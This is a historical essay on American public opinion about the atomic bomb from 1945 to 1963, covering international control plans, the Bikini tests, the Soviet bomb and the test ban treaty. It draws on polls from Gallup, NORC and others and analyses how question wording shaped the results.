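People gave two main reasons for their confidence: the scientists who had invented the bomb could surely invent a defense against it, and the United States "always keeps ahead". Their confidence had some basis, since radar and better anti-aircraft guns had made several new weapons less effective during the war. But a defense against atomic bombs has to be much better than a defense against ordinary ones. In the Second World War, defenders who shot down one bomber in ten on a raid were doing very well, because an air force could not bear such losses for long. If a hundred bombers each carried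 an atomic bomb, the same defense would let ninety of them through on the first day.

People who were relatively well informed about world affairs were also widely confident of a defense. The prediction was wrong, since the United States had no defense that could have stopped a determined atomic attack when the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949. This suggests that following the news may not correct such mistakes. Eberhart suspected that newspapers and radio had repeated the warnings about foreign bombs more than the warnings about defense, but she had not examined the coverage. Polls about missile defense in the 1960s found similar confidence.

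### Accepting a fact and then reasoning without it

The study's most important finding was that some people knew a relevant fact and did not use it. For example, a shopkeeper might have told an interviewer that other countries would have the bomb in a few years, and then that the bomb had made peace easier to keep, since fear of it would stop any other country from starting a war with the United States.

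His explanation depends on the United States being the only country with the bomb, or at least far ahead of the rest. But he has just said that its monopoly will end in a few years, so by his own forecast the reason for peace will soon be gone. He still believes the forecast and would repeat it if asked, but he doesn't consider it when he thinks about peace. Eberhart describes a large group who made the same argument that the bomb kept the peace, and many of them also said that other countries would probably have it before long. She wrote that the monopoly kept its "central position" in their thinking.

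A poll could easily fail to show this. It would record a correct answer about the spread of the bomb and an opinion about peace, and a reader might assume that the person had based the opinion on that knowledge.

Some people gave a different argument for peace, that no government would dare start a war when any side might use so terrible a weapon. Eberhart thought this expressed more hope than conviction and let people stop thinking about the problem. Eberhart may be right about their motives, but the argument is consistent with the spread of the bomb, because it relies on both sides being afraid. The strategist Bernard Brodie made a similar case in 1946, and it later became the basis of nuclear deterrence. So people who said that fear of the bomb would keep the peace were ignoring the facts only if they meant that other countries would fear the United States but not the reverse.

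Views on the United Nations followed the same pattern. Interviewers asked about United Nations control only if people had some idea of what the organization was, which removed many answers from people with no real opinion. Those who were asked were overwhelmingly opposed, as most people had been when Gallup asked about the secret. Judging by their explanations, most thought the proposal meant giving the secret away to foreign countries.

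They were partly right, because the American plan of June 1946 would have released technical information in stages. But the plan also called for an international agency to own or manage the dangerous plants and inspect the rest. People who pictured a government official handing over blueprints were rejecting a much simpler and more reckless proposal than the actual plan.

Most of these opponents had said moments earlier that other countries could develop the bomb fairly soon. If so, keeping the secret would protect the United States for only a few years. Many of them never raised the obvious question of what would protect it afterward.

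Eberhart found something similar in people's views of world affairs generally. People overwhelmingly rejected the idea that the United States should keep to itself or use its army and navy to make others obey. Those who knew of the United Nations agreed that the United States should have no more say in it than any other large nation, and that the UN should have the power to settle disputes involving the United States. On particular decisions, though, people thought mainly of immediate American interests. A majority opposed a loan to Britain, and the most common complaint about the government's foreign policy was that it was "giving in" too much.

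They believed that the United States did not want to start a war, and that the whole world was therefore safe from atomic attack as long as only Americans had the bomb. Very few considered that other countries might see this monopoly as a threat.

### Whether these people were really inconsistent

People could expect the bomb to spread and still have good reasons to oppose United Nations control. They might value a delay, as some people may already have done in 1945. They might also distrust the Soviet Union. Most people in the study thought the United States could not depend on Soviet friendship, and hardly anyone was consistently favorable to the Soviet Union. People who expected it to break any agreement could oppose control however long they thought the secret would last.

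A third possible reason for wanting to keep the bomb secret is that people expected a defense against it. If a person believed that other countries would have the bomb in five years and that the United States would have a defense in four, keeping the secret until then was logical. Well over a third of the public expected the defense to come first, though that belief about the technology was mistaken.

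Eberhart would presumably reply that people did not say these things. She had their explanations, and many opponents gave no sign of having connected the spread of the bomb with the question of control. Those explanations are better evidence than any poll of the time could provide, but they are not conclusive, because people leave out steps that seem obvious to them and few give an interviewer a complete argument.

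Eberhart reports no split-ballot experiment, which could have tested the point more directly. In such an experiment, interviewers would have told only half of the sample that another country would have the bomb within a year, and then asked everyone about United Nations control.

Scientists who campaigned for international control in 1946 argued that the secret of the bomb would not last and that no defense against it was possible. Eberhart warned that repeating these claims would not necessarily make people more concerned. She had good grounds for saying this about the first claim, since most people already accepted it and still opposed international control. She had weaker grounds for the second, because most people did not yet accept it and nobody knew how they would react if they did.

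### Half the public was not worried

Interviewers asked how worried people in the country were about the atomic bomb, and then, "How about yourself?" Half said they were not worried at all, and many others said they worried very little. A quarter said they were worried. Asking about other people first probably made it easier to admit to fear, but some respondents may still have hidden it.

Only one in seven of the unworried half, or about 7 percent of the public, gave reasons for doubting the danger, for example that the United States alone had the bomb, that nobody would ever use it, or that there would be a defense. Only about 1 percent of respondents said that others had exaggerated the danger. A smaller group felt personally safe, because they were too old to expect to see another war or lived somewhere that no enemy would bother to attack.

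Most of the rest accepted that the bomb was dangerous but gave reasons for not worrying that would apply to almost any distant problem. They said that there was no use worrying about what they could not help, that they were too busy, or that it was a matter for the government and the scientists. One man said he knew that the bomb could wipe out cities, "but I let the government worry about it". A builder said that his business was complicated enough. Another person compared living with the bomb to living in earthquake country, where it would do no good to go to bed worrying every night. An apple picker who earned a dollar a bushel said that he had everything he needed, and added, "Let it come."

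A few people took comfort in the bomb's power, saying that "you wouldn't even know it if one hit" or that it could not make anyone deader than a bullet could.

People who were not worried about the bomb were only a little more optimistic than worried people in their answers about foreign bombs and an American defense. If beliefs about the danger had determined who worried, the two groups' answers should have differed much more. This counts against Eberhart's suggestion that faith in American science explained a good deal of the public's complacency. Her other explanation, that most people paid little attention to anything outside their daily lives, including the bomb, fits the answers better.

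Cottrell and Eberhart found no solid evidence that many Americans felt guilty about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although some writers of the time thought they did. In August 1945, 85 percent had approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities, according to Graham.

### What changed between June and August

On July 1, 1946, an American plane dropped the first Bikini bomb over the target fleet. The bomb missed its aiming point by several hundred yards and sank five ships. On July 25 the navy exploded the second bomb underwater. The blast sank more ships and drenched most of the others in radioactive spray.

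Eberhart found that people in August still saw the atomic bomb as unlike any other weapon, even though many were surprised that the bombs had not destroyed more of the fleet.

A pair of polls by the Psychological Corporation, a New York research firm, allows a more exact comparison. They date from the same two months and were probably the polling half of the study. Both asked whether other countries already knew how to make atomic bombs. People who did not say yes were then asked how long it would take another country to learn. These are the answers in Graham's appendix, as shares of everyone in the poll:

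| Answer | June 1946 | August 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries already know how | 60% | 56% |
| One will learn soon, or within five years | 21% | 22% |
| One will learn later than that | 7% | 7% |
| No opinion on how long | 12% | 15% |

In the first two rows combined, 81 percent in June and 78 percent in August thought that other countries knew how to make the bomb or would learn within five years. The largest change is the 4-point fall in the first row. By the usual formula, each poll would need about 1,200 people to distinguish a 4-point fall from chance. Even if the fall was real, it was small given that the government had set off atomic bombs in front of the world's press between the polls.

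People learned about the tests, but the tests had little effect on what they expected from other countries. Graham ranks questions on nuclear matters by how many people could answer them, and his ranking gives rough figures for the Bikini questions. No more than 63 percent could name the targets in June, and at least 72 percent could in August. In Minnesota, 94 percent had heard of the tests by that summer.

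Graham reaches a similar conclusion from the wider record, in which opinion on international control changed little or not at all despite the tests. But the 1946 comparison alone can't show that the tests had no effect. Bikini may have reassured people who noticed the ships still afloat and alarmed people who noticed the mushroom cloud, and these changes would offset each other in the totals.

June was also a poor baseline. The same ranking implies that between 72 and 79 percent of people already knew in June that the tests were coming, and months of publicity may have changed some minds before the first interview. Other atomic news that summer could also have affected opinion. The American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the plan for international control to the United Nations on June 14, and on August 1 Truman signed a law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Baruch's plan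 probably had little effect on the comparison, since NORC found in July that only 29 percent had heard of it. But the researchers had no comparison group of Americans who had missed the news of Bikini, so they could link any change, or lack of change, to the tests only by its timing.

The tests may also have been less vivid to the public than to the reporters who watched them. Only a third of people in the study remembered seeing any film of an atomic bomb. Those who had seen one often said it gave them their best idea of the bomb's destructive power, though they had learned most of their facts elsewhere. Everyone else heard about Bikini on the radio or read about it in the newspaper.

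Eberhart expected a threatening incident involving the bomb to cause a strong public reaction. The surveys could not test this prediction, because the Bikini bombs were American, the government had announced the tests in advance, and the targets were empty ships thousands of miles away.

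## Support for international control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1950

In 1946 most Americans who rejected United Nations control of the bomb thought it meant giving the secret to foreign countries. By that summer, however, their government was proposing an international body that would take over the dangerous parts of the atomic industry in every country, including the United States.

### What the plans would have required

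In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, and by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had headed Los Alamos during the war, led its consultants and wrote much of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which they finished in March.

Oppenheimer's group thought inspection alone would fail. If every country ran its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the product. The group therefore wanted a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own every uranium mine and refinery and every plant that could make bomb material. Any government that mined uranium for itself would then be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the uranium was for.

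Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing it with another form of the same element so that it would not explode. The scientists believed this would work, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing is not technically possible. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

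President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch changed the proposal in several ways. Five days after he presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a plan of his own.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The authority owns mines, refineries and dangerous plants | The authority owns or manages dangerous plants, but private companies keep mining and refining | No international ownership |
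| Inspection | The authority licenses and inspects civilian plants | The same, after an early survey of Soviet resources | A United Nations committee checks that countries comply |
| Punishment | No fixed penalties | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Veto | Stays | Does not apply to atomic matters | Stays |
| American bombs | Go to the authority in stages | Go at a late stage | Destroyed within three months |

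Under the United Nations Charter, the Soviet Union could veto any punishment by the Security Council, even if inspectors found a hidden Soviet bomb factory. Baruch wanted to remove that power. The Acheson-Lilienthal group had considered this and decided against it, according to Graham, because it would practically guarantee a Soviet refusal. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless anyway, since the only real penalty was the threat of war, and countries could make that threat without the Council's approval.

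Each side would have had to take the larger risk under the other's plan. Baruch's early survey would have revealed where Soviet uranium and factories were while the United States still had its bombs and could back out. Gromyko's three-month deadline would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could be sure the Soviet Union was not building bombs. On December 30, 1946, the United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

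### Four questions from the autumn of 1945

Pollsters had begun asking about United Nations control of the bomb in August 1945, before any of these plans existed. That autumn, between 17 and 67 percent of Americans favored some form of international control, depending on the question:

| What people could support | In favor | The alternative | What the question left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the secret under the Security Council | 17% | Keeping it (71%) | Anything that other countries would give up |
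| Relying for defense on a world organization that stops every country from using atomic bombs | 48% | Relying on better American bombs (43%) | How the organization would do it, and the secret |
| A United Nations law against making atomic bombs, with a world detective force | 54% | A world police force with atomic bombs (31%) | Whether people wanted either |
| An agreement among the powers never to use atomic bombs in war | About 67% | No agreement | Inspection, punishment, and any limit on making bombs |

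Gallup's question about the Security Council described a poor bargain for the United States, which would give something up with no mention of anything in return. The Council had not yet met and had no inspectors or laboratories.

NORC's question about relying on a world organization did include a drawback for the United States. But it also referred to the organization's "ability" to stop countries from using atomic bombs, which nobody had demonstrated. Respondents who liked the idea but doubted it would work had no good answer.

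NORC then asked the same people which of two methods would work best if the world organization did try (the full wording is in Jackson's compilation). One was a world police force with atomic bombs, while countries remained free to develop their own. The other was for the United Nations to become "a kind of world government" that could forbid any country to make atomic bombs and set up "a world-wide FBI" to enforce the ban. This was the most radical of the four proposals, and 54 percent chose it. Choosing it did not necessarily mean wanting it, since people were asked only what would work best. At least 6 percent of the sample chose it without having preferred the world organization in the previous question, since only 48 percent had done so.

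The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* reports that nearly 70 percent believed atomic weapons should never be used again. People were asked whether they supported an agreement never to use the bomb, which would have let every country go on building bombs. The museum's summary leaves out the agreement and makes the public sound more opposed to the bomb than it was. In a *Fortune* survey from the same autumn, 76 percent said that the United States had been right to use both bombs on cities or should quickly have used many more.

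These answers can be consistent. Someone could want to keep the engineering secret and also want the United Nations to stop everyone from making bombs, because a country can close its bomb factories without revealing how they worked. That person would be among the 71 percent who rejected Security Council control and also among the 48, 54 and 67 percent. If Gallup's and NORC's samples were alike, at least about a fifth of the public wanted both to keep the secret and to rely on a world organization.

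Supporters of control could truthfully quote the 67 percent, and opponents the 17 percent. A senator could not have predicted from either figure how voters would react to the Baruch Plan, because it combined inspection, which they liked, with other provisions they disliked.

### Which views held and which moved

Graham collected 131 questions on the subject from 35 national and four state surveys, and sorted them into eleven issues:

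| Issue | Prevailing view | Change, 1945 to 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding talks on control | For | Support slipped but stayed ahead |
| International ownership of atomic plants | Narrowly for | Little, from 1947 |
| International inspection | Strongly for | Support slipped slightly |
| Sharing the secret | Strongly against | Little until 1949 |
| Having used the bomb on Japan | Approved | Little |
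| The government's atomic policy | Satisfied | Little, in two surveys |
| Whether other countries would get the bomb | Yes | Little |
| Chances that talks would succeed | Poor | More pessimistic |
| American disarmament as a first step | Against | More opposed |
| Building more bombs | Split in 1945 | Toward building |
| Soviet cooperation | Doubtful | More doubtful |

He concludes that opinion was mostly stable, which counts against theories that the public is moody about foreign affairs. Where views did change, they moved toward the positions of opponents of international control.

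The evidence for some of these shifts is weaker than it looks. Graham reports that opposition to the United States handing over its bombs on its own rose from 52 percent in June 1946 to 68 percent in November, but his appendix shows that Gallup asked different questions in the two months. In June it asked whether the United States should turn over all its armed forces and weapons, including atomic bombs, to a world parliament, "provided that other countries did the same". In November it asked whether the United States should stop making atomic bombs and destroy the ones it had, to prove its good intentions. The June proposal was far more sweeping but required other countries to join in, whereas the November one had the United States acting alone, so the 16-point difference could have appeared without any change in opinion.

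That same November, NORC asked whether the United States should stop making bombs for one year while countries tried to work out a system of control. Slightly more people said yes than no, a much more favorable response than the larger proposal had received. The public's reaction to an American gesture therefore depended a great deal on whether the country could reverse it.

The figures on building bombs have a similar weakness. Graham counts the 48 percent who preferred a world organization in 1945 as opponents of building bombs, and compares them with those who wanted to stop production in 1946, who were a third of respondents at first and a quarter later. He accepts that the questions differ too much to measure how much opinion changed.

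A better test comes from a set of questions that NORC asked three times. It asked whether people would favor international control if, once the system was in place, it meant accepting certain conditions. These are the shares in favor:

| Condition | February 1947 | October 1947 | October 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting United Nations inspectors check every country | 67% | 79% | 77% |
| Stopping the production of atomic bombs | 53% | 59% | 68% |
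| Placing atomic factories under an international agency | 51% | 55% | 54% |
| Giving the agency all the information it needs about atomic energy | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| Destroying all existing bombs | 39% | 40% | 57% |

These conditions are close to those in the real plans. In 1947, a slim majority would accept international control of the factories, the most radical idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Most people would not accept destroying the bombs or giving the agency all the information, even after a working system existed. A treaty needed all three. Unless the popular parts won over people who disliked the rest, no more than about 40 percent would have supported the whole package.

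The word "secret" made a difference here too. In October 1946, only 18 percent told Gallup that the Security Council should control the secret. Four months later, 40 percent told NORC that they would give an international agency "all the information it needs". The two questions concerned much the same information, but the word "secret" was not the only difference between them. NORC's question also gave a reason for the transfer and described a finished system of control.

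There is less evidence on the other disputed parts of Baruch's plan. Graham found that removing the veto was popular, but he found no poll on Baruch's "swift" penalties. The closest evidence is that 77 percent thought an international organization should be able to punish people who tried to make atomic weapons. That question was about individual lawbreakers, and going to war with a country that broke the treaty would be much more serious.

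Few people knew the plan in any detail. About half had heard of it by February 1947 (Graham gives 45 percent in one place and 55 in another). In June 1948, after two years of negotiation, 63 percent knew that the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on control, but more than half of these people could not name a point of disagreement. The most common answer, from 20 percent of them, was that Russia wanted the secret and the United States would not give it. Only 7 percent mentioned inspection, and 6 percent mentioned the Soviet demand that the United States destroy its bombs.

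In the same survey, 44 percent said they took a great deal of interest in news about controlling the bomb, compared with 45 percent for relations with Russia and 83 percent for the cost of living.

### Expecting less from the Soviet Union

Americans' expectations of the Soviet Union changed more than almost anything else in this record. Graham averaged the share of people who thought it would cooperate with the United States:

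| Period | Average share expecting cooperation |
|---|---|
| February to June 1942 | 41% |
| July 1942 to September 1945 | 48% |
| October 1945 to December 1946 | 37% |
| February 1947 to September 1949 | 22% |

Even during the wartime alliance, a majority rarely expected cooperation. Pollsters had to stop asking about cooperation "after the war" once the war ended, and the new wording may account for part of the drop from 48 to 37 percent. The change in wording does not affect the later fall to 22 percent.

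Expectations of Russian cooperation fell steeply, but Lydgate (1947), in *The Cold War and Public Opinion*, overstated the decline. He wrote that within a year of Japan's defeat "almost nobody" expected cooperation. More than a third still did, which he should have known as editor of the Gallup Poll. He also reported that 65 percent expected another war within 25 years. NORC had found 44 percent in September 1945, which supports his account of growing pessimism, though the two firms' questions may not match.

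Majorities continued to support international control even as trust fell. In July 1946, 58 percent preferred some eventual system of control to leaving each country free to make its own bombs. In February 1947, 55 percent wanted all countries to let a United Nations agency control the production of atomic energy, and in June 1950, 58 percent wanted all countries to agree to international control. Because the question wording changed each time, these polls cannot rule out a small shift in support, but a drop as large as the fall in trust is very unlikely.

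In NORC's survey of February 1947, 28 percent thought control had a very good chance of working and wanted to try it, while another 32 percent gave it only a fair chance but still wanted to try. More than half of the 60 percent who wanted to try control therefore had doubts about it, which helps to explain how people could want an agreement with a government they distrusted. A further 15 percent thought control had a fair chance but was not worth the risk, and 13 percent thought it could not possibly work.

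Distrust may have made inspection more attractive, because a country needs inspectors most when it expects the other side to cheat. Support for inspection rose from 67 to 79 percent between February and October 1947, when trust was near its lowest. People may also have liked inspection because they pictured inspectors in Russia rather than in the United States. In March 1946, NORC asked supporters of inspection whether they would still want it if inspectors could search American property and learn how the United States made its bombs. More said yes than no, but they were not a majority.

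By 1947 most people also thought the American monopoly was over. In June, 65 percent told Gallup that some other country was making atomic bombs, and by October most believed that Russia was producing them in quantity, though Russia had not yet built one. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the public was about as wrong as General Groves, who had forecast that Russia would need twenty years to build a bomb, but in the opposite direction.

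The mistaken belief that Russia already had atomic bombs seems not to have weakened support for secrecy, even though there is little point in hiding a method from a country that already uses it. In the same month as Gallup's survey, 71 percent of people in a Minnesota poll said that the United States should not turn its "atomic bomb secrets" over to a United Nations commission. The poll covered only one state, and nobody has published a breakdown showing whether people who held this belief were less keen on secrecy. But if the belief had mattered much, opposition to sharing should have softened by 1947.

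### What the Soviet test changed

On September 23, 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The news confirmed what most Americans had believed for two years, which may be why the surveys show no sign of panic. When NORC repeated its questions in October, people were more willing to accept several forms of control.

Support for destroying all existing bombs rose the most, from 40 to 57 percent, and a majority against became a majority in favor. Support for ending production rose from 59 to 68 percent. Supporters of giving an international agency the information it needed outnumbered opponents for the first time, by 45 percent to 40. Two years earlier, 41 percent had been in favor and 48 percent opposed.

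However, NORC had also changed the questions. In 1947 it asked about conditions that "we" would have to meet, and in 1949 about conditions for "we, and all other countries". People who had feared that only the United States would destroy its bombs could now say yes without having changed their view.

The surveys can't separate the effect of the Soviet test from that of the new wording, but two of the questions offer a partial check. NORC had always asked about inspecting every country, so that wording stayed the same, and support hardly changed (79 percent before the test and 77 percent after). The test therefore did not make people more supportive of control in general. NORC did add other countries to the question about factories, but support still did not rise (55 percent before and 54 percent after), so the new wording did not automatically produce more favorable answers. It probably mattered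 most for destroying the bombs, where it makes a great difference whether the other side does the same. The test gave people a reason to care about that, because the Soviet Union now had something to destroy.

The plurality for sharing information was small. Chance could produce a 4-point rise in support between two polls of 1,000 people, but the 8-point fall in opposition is less likely to be due to chance. Graham's record runs to 1953 but has no later survey with the same question, so it doesn't show how long the plurality lasted.

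People became more willing to accept international control, but not more hopeful that it would happen. NORC asked people who rated the chances of an agreement as good or poor to explain their rating. About 77 percent gave reasons for pessimism, most often that Russia would never agree or change, and 17 percent gave reasons for optimism. Of those asked, 4 percent thought that having the bomb would make Russia more willing to accept control, and 9 percent thought it would make Russia less willing.

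A few months later, Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Just before the announcement, 49 percent told Gallup that the country should try again for an agreement with Russia on the atomic bomb "before we try to make a Hydrogen bomb". Just afterward, 69 percent said it should try again for an agreement covering both bombs. Graham treats the response as a dramatic change in attitudes, but much of the 20-point rise probably came from the change in wording, because only the first question asked people to support delaying the new weapon.

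### Whether opinion shaped policy

Graham argues that public opinion influenced American policy at every stage, and that its influence depended on how large the majority was. He draws these thresholds from four arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980:

| Share of the public | Influence on policy |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | Rarely influences officials |
| 50 to 59% | A popular president can defy it, but gives opponents an opening |
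| 60 to 69% | Influences policy even against powerful agencies |
| 70 to 79% | Decides policy and deters challenges |
| 80% or more | Sweeps opposition away |

In the atomic negotiations, policy seems to have followed public opinion more closely where the majority was larger. More than 70 percent of the public wanted international control in principle, and Truman agreed to negotiate even though Byrnes, the Secretary of the Navy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Groves had all opposed Stimson's proposal for it. Only a little over half supported international ownership, and Baruch left uranium mines in private hands after their owners lobbied him.

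Truman could not have been responding to the surveys that Graham cites for support above 70 percent. They come from December 1945 and March 1946, and he had told Congress on October 3, 1945 that he would seek talks. Nor could Baruch have been responding to the surveys with a majority for international ownership, which began in February 1947, eight months after he presented his plan. Opinion may have been the same before anyone measured it, though, and politicians may have sensed it in ways other than polls.

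Applying the thresholds also means assuming that a policy has one level of support. In the autumn of 1945, support for some kind of international control was 17, 48, 54 or 67 percent, depending on the poll question. An analyst who already knows what the government did can pick the question whose result fits.

Records of what officials read and said are better evidence. According to Graham, the cabinet heard polling results on sharing the secret at its meeting in September 1945, and Truman later wrote that turning the bomb over to Russia had not been "a matter for discussion". In December, Byrnes asked for a confidential national survey on control, which NORC completed within 24 hours at considerable expense. Graham thinks the survey strengthened Byrnes's growing support for negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe say he changed his mind because the American bomb had not helped him bargain with the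 Soviet Union, though he could have had both reasons.

Baruch followed the polls closely. He had staff analyze press reactions, used Gallup's figures to judge the strength of his position, and kept in touch with groups that favored control to anticipate their arguments. He saw that he was vulnerable on disarmament, which the public liked, and asked several times for permission to talk about it, but Truman refused. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took up disarmament that November, as Baruch had feared.

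When one of Baruch's colleagues suggested to Gromyko that they end the talks, Baruch was furious. He wanted to continue "until the public generally come to the opinion we have". That autumn, polls suggested that support for building bombs had grown and trust in the Soviet Union had fallen, and Baruch got permission to close the talks by the end of the year.

He also organized an attack on Henry Wallace as an appeaser. Wallace had publicly challenged the administration's Soviet policy and lost his place in the cabinet. Gallup found that 40 percent of the public had heard of Wallace's criticism, and that 80 percent of these people sided with Byrnes. About a third of the whole public therefore sided with Byrnes, and most Americans had not taken a side.

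Graham sees Baruch as proof that public opinion mattered, since Baruch planned his moves around it. The same record supports Zaidi and Dafoe, who think that elite opinion was "paramount" and that elites could shape public opinion. They agree that the public set some limits. Officials did not fully explore an "atomic league", for example, because it involved preventive war, which was unpopular. But Zaidi and Dafoe also describe officials and negotiators using leaks and briefings to win support. For example, Baruch's team told reporters anonymously that the United States could not accept Gromyko's plan.

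These examples show that elites tried to manage opinion, but not that they succeeded. Most of the views in Graham's record barely changed, whatever officials said. The fall in trust in the Soviet Union is the most likely case of successful persuasion, but the Soviets also gave Americans reasons for distrust, such as their delay in withdrawing troops from Iran in 1946. When Winston Churchill warned of an "iron curtain" across Europe in March of that year, no more than 31 percent of Americans approved of the speech, though they were coming to share his suspicions. Speeches like his may have persuaded people slowly, or people may have been reacting to the same events as he was.

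Elites had more control over what the public's support for talks would lead to. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up on an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. People could see that the negotiations they had asked for were taking place, but few knew enough about the terms to judge whether their government was trying to succeed. Among those who criticized its atomic policy in February 1947, 48 percent thought that it had not guarded the secret well enough, and only 10 percent thought that it was trying too hard to keep the secret. Even a more determined effort might have failed, since Stalin's bomb program continued throughout the talks and historians doubt that he expected an agreement either.

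Officials could also act on a mistaken view of public opinion. According to Graham, they assumed after the Soviet test that the public would become hysterical, and this was a major reason they decided to expand the stockpile and build the hydrogen bomb. But in October 1949, 68 percent of Americans were willing to stop making atomic bombs if every other country did the same under international control. Even without that assumption, fear of falling behind the Soviet Union might well have led officials to the same decisions.

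## Test bans, missile defence and the nuclear freeze, 1954 to 1988

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Bravo. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. Until then, Americans had feared that an enemy might drop a bomb on them. But fallout, the radioactive material that an explosion throws up and the wind carries, could reach them from their own government's tests. The Indian prime minister called for a ban on testing, the Pope warned about fallout at Easter, and the White House received a lot of mail asking it to stop the tests.

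### More knowledge of fallout, but steady support for testing

In March 1955, 17 percent of Americans could tell Gallup what fallout was. By November 1961, 56 percent could, which Graham calls the largest rise in public knowledge of any nuclear or arms control issue. In a University of Michigan survey in April 1957, a third of people had heard nothing about radioactive fallout, a quarter could describe it only vaguely, and 27 percent knew some facts about it.

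More people also came to see fallout as dangerous. In April 1957, 52 percent told Gallup that the current tests posed a real danger. But many of them seem to have had future harm in mind, because in November 1961, 61 percent did not think the air yet contained enough fallout to endanger health. Between 1958 and 1963, only about 10 to 20 percent gave fallout as a reason to stop testing or sign a treaty.

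Support for testing rose and fell as this knowledge spread. A month after Bravo, 71 percent wanted to go ahead with the remaining hydrogen bomb tests. In November 1961, more people opposed than favored new American tests in the atmosphere, but by March 1962 at least 60 percent favored them. President Kennedy had announced that the tests would resume, and some people may have followed his lead, although nobody had shown in the meantime that fallout was safer.

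Graham's figures for April 1957 also suggest that fear of fallout had little to do with support for a test ban. He reports that between 60 and 69 percent of the public wanted a ban that also bound the Soviet Union, and that 29 percent both wanted such a ban and thought fallout dangerous. Since 52 percent thought fallout dangerous, between 31 and 36 percent would have held both views if the two were unrelated. If fear of fallout had been creating support for a ban, the overlap should have been larger than this, but it was slightly smaller.

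### Stopping alone or stopping together

In March 1955, NORC asked whether the United States should continue its hydrogen bomb tests or stop them now. It then asked the 80 percent who wanted to continue whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia and the United States, to sign an agreement to stop. The two answers together divide the public like this:

| Position | Share |
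|---|---|
| Stop American tests now | 15% |
| Keep testing, but an agreement by all countries to stop would be good | 50% |
| Keep testing, and an agreement would be bad | 27% |
| No opinion | 8% |

Eighty percent wanted to continue testing, and 65 percent would have accepted a treaty, assuming, as Graham does, that the 15 percent who wanted to stop at once would also have accepted one. Supporters of testing and supporters of a ban could therefore each truthfully claim a majority, and half the public belonged to both.

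Graham thinks earlier scholars called opinion on testing volatile because they mixed up these two subjects. On a single graph of all the polls from 1945 to 1963, opinion seems to swing wildly. When he separates them, support averages 60 percent for continued testing and 67 percent for an agreement with the Soviet Union, and both series are steadier. He raises the average for an agreement to 73 percent by leaving out three questions, one of which presented the treaty as a Russian proposal. That omission makes opinion look firmer than it was, because opponents of a real treaty could also call it a Russian idea.

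The evidence on verification is less direct. In July 1957 the Minnesota Poll told people that the Russians had proposed a two- or three-year halt to testing and had offered a plan to supervise it. 80 percent said that the United States could not count on Russia to keep the agreement. The Soviet promise of supervision left most people unmoved, but the question was about trust, so it doesn't show how many would have supported a ban with inspectors they believed in.

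Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed a halt to large hydrogen bomb tests. Graham says Stevenson either called for the United States to stop on its own or failed to make clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. President Eisenhower attacked the idea as one-sided and insisted on strict verification. During the campaign, and for about six months afterward, opinion on testing split sharply along party lines, which it had not done before. Many voters were probably taking an elite cue, meaning they adopted their candidate's position instead of working out their own.

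Well-educated people also seem to have followed the president. In 1955 and 1956 they were less likely than the general public to support a test ban agreement. After Eisenhower began to speak in favor of one in 1957, they became more likely to support it than the general public, whose support had been high all along.

### What changed before the treaty of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. In a March 1960 poll, during the pause, 51 percent of Minnesotans thought it would be a poor idea to start testing again that year, and 28 percent thought it a good one. This is the only poll in Graham's record in which a majority opposed American tests in the atmosphere. By the summer of 1961, before the Soviet Union broke the pause, most Americans wanted to resume testing. After both countries had resumed, 89 percent of Minnesotans approved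 of the American decision to do so.

These swings concerned whether the United States should hold back from testing while the talks were stalled. Support for a mutual ban stayed high, so it can't explain why a treaty came in 1963 rather than 1957. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the public and pushed Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev toward an agreement. The two governments also settled for a partial ban, which prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, the oceans and outer space, as Wiesner and York explain in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964). Allowing underground tests, which were much harder to detect from abroad, let them avoid their dispute over inspectors on Soviet soil.

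Until 1962, test-ban campaigners had mostly talked about fallout and a pause in testing. In the spring of 1963 they began to stress that a treaty would bind both sides, something most people already wanted. Graham says they arrived at this argument more by luck than by study, and that Kennedy learned how popular a mutual ban was from the reactions of crowds at his speeches. The polls that showed strong support for the treaty came out after negotiators had initialed it in July, but in time to influence the Senate, which approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

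Some of Kennedy's advisers thought he regretted not having sought a ban on all tests. But in a private count that May, such a ban had been ten votes short in the Senate, and the Soviet government still opposed inspections. Better polling alone would not have removed either obstacle.

Most Americans still did not trust the Soviet Union. In November 1963, 73 percent said its agreement to the treaty did not mean Russia had become more peaceful.

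Many people had no opinion on the test ban treaty or had not heard of it. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) cites a survey in which 21.5 percent of men and 47.3 percent of women fell into this group, while 13.6 percent of men and 12.5 percent of women opposed the treaty. That leaves about 65 percent of men and 40 percent of women in favor. Among those with an opinion, support was about 83 percent for men and 76 percent for women, so a pollster who left out everyone else could have reported overwhelming approval.

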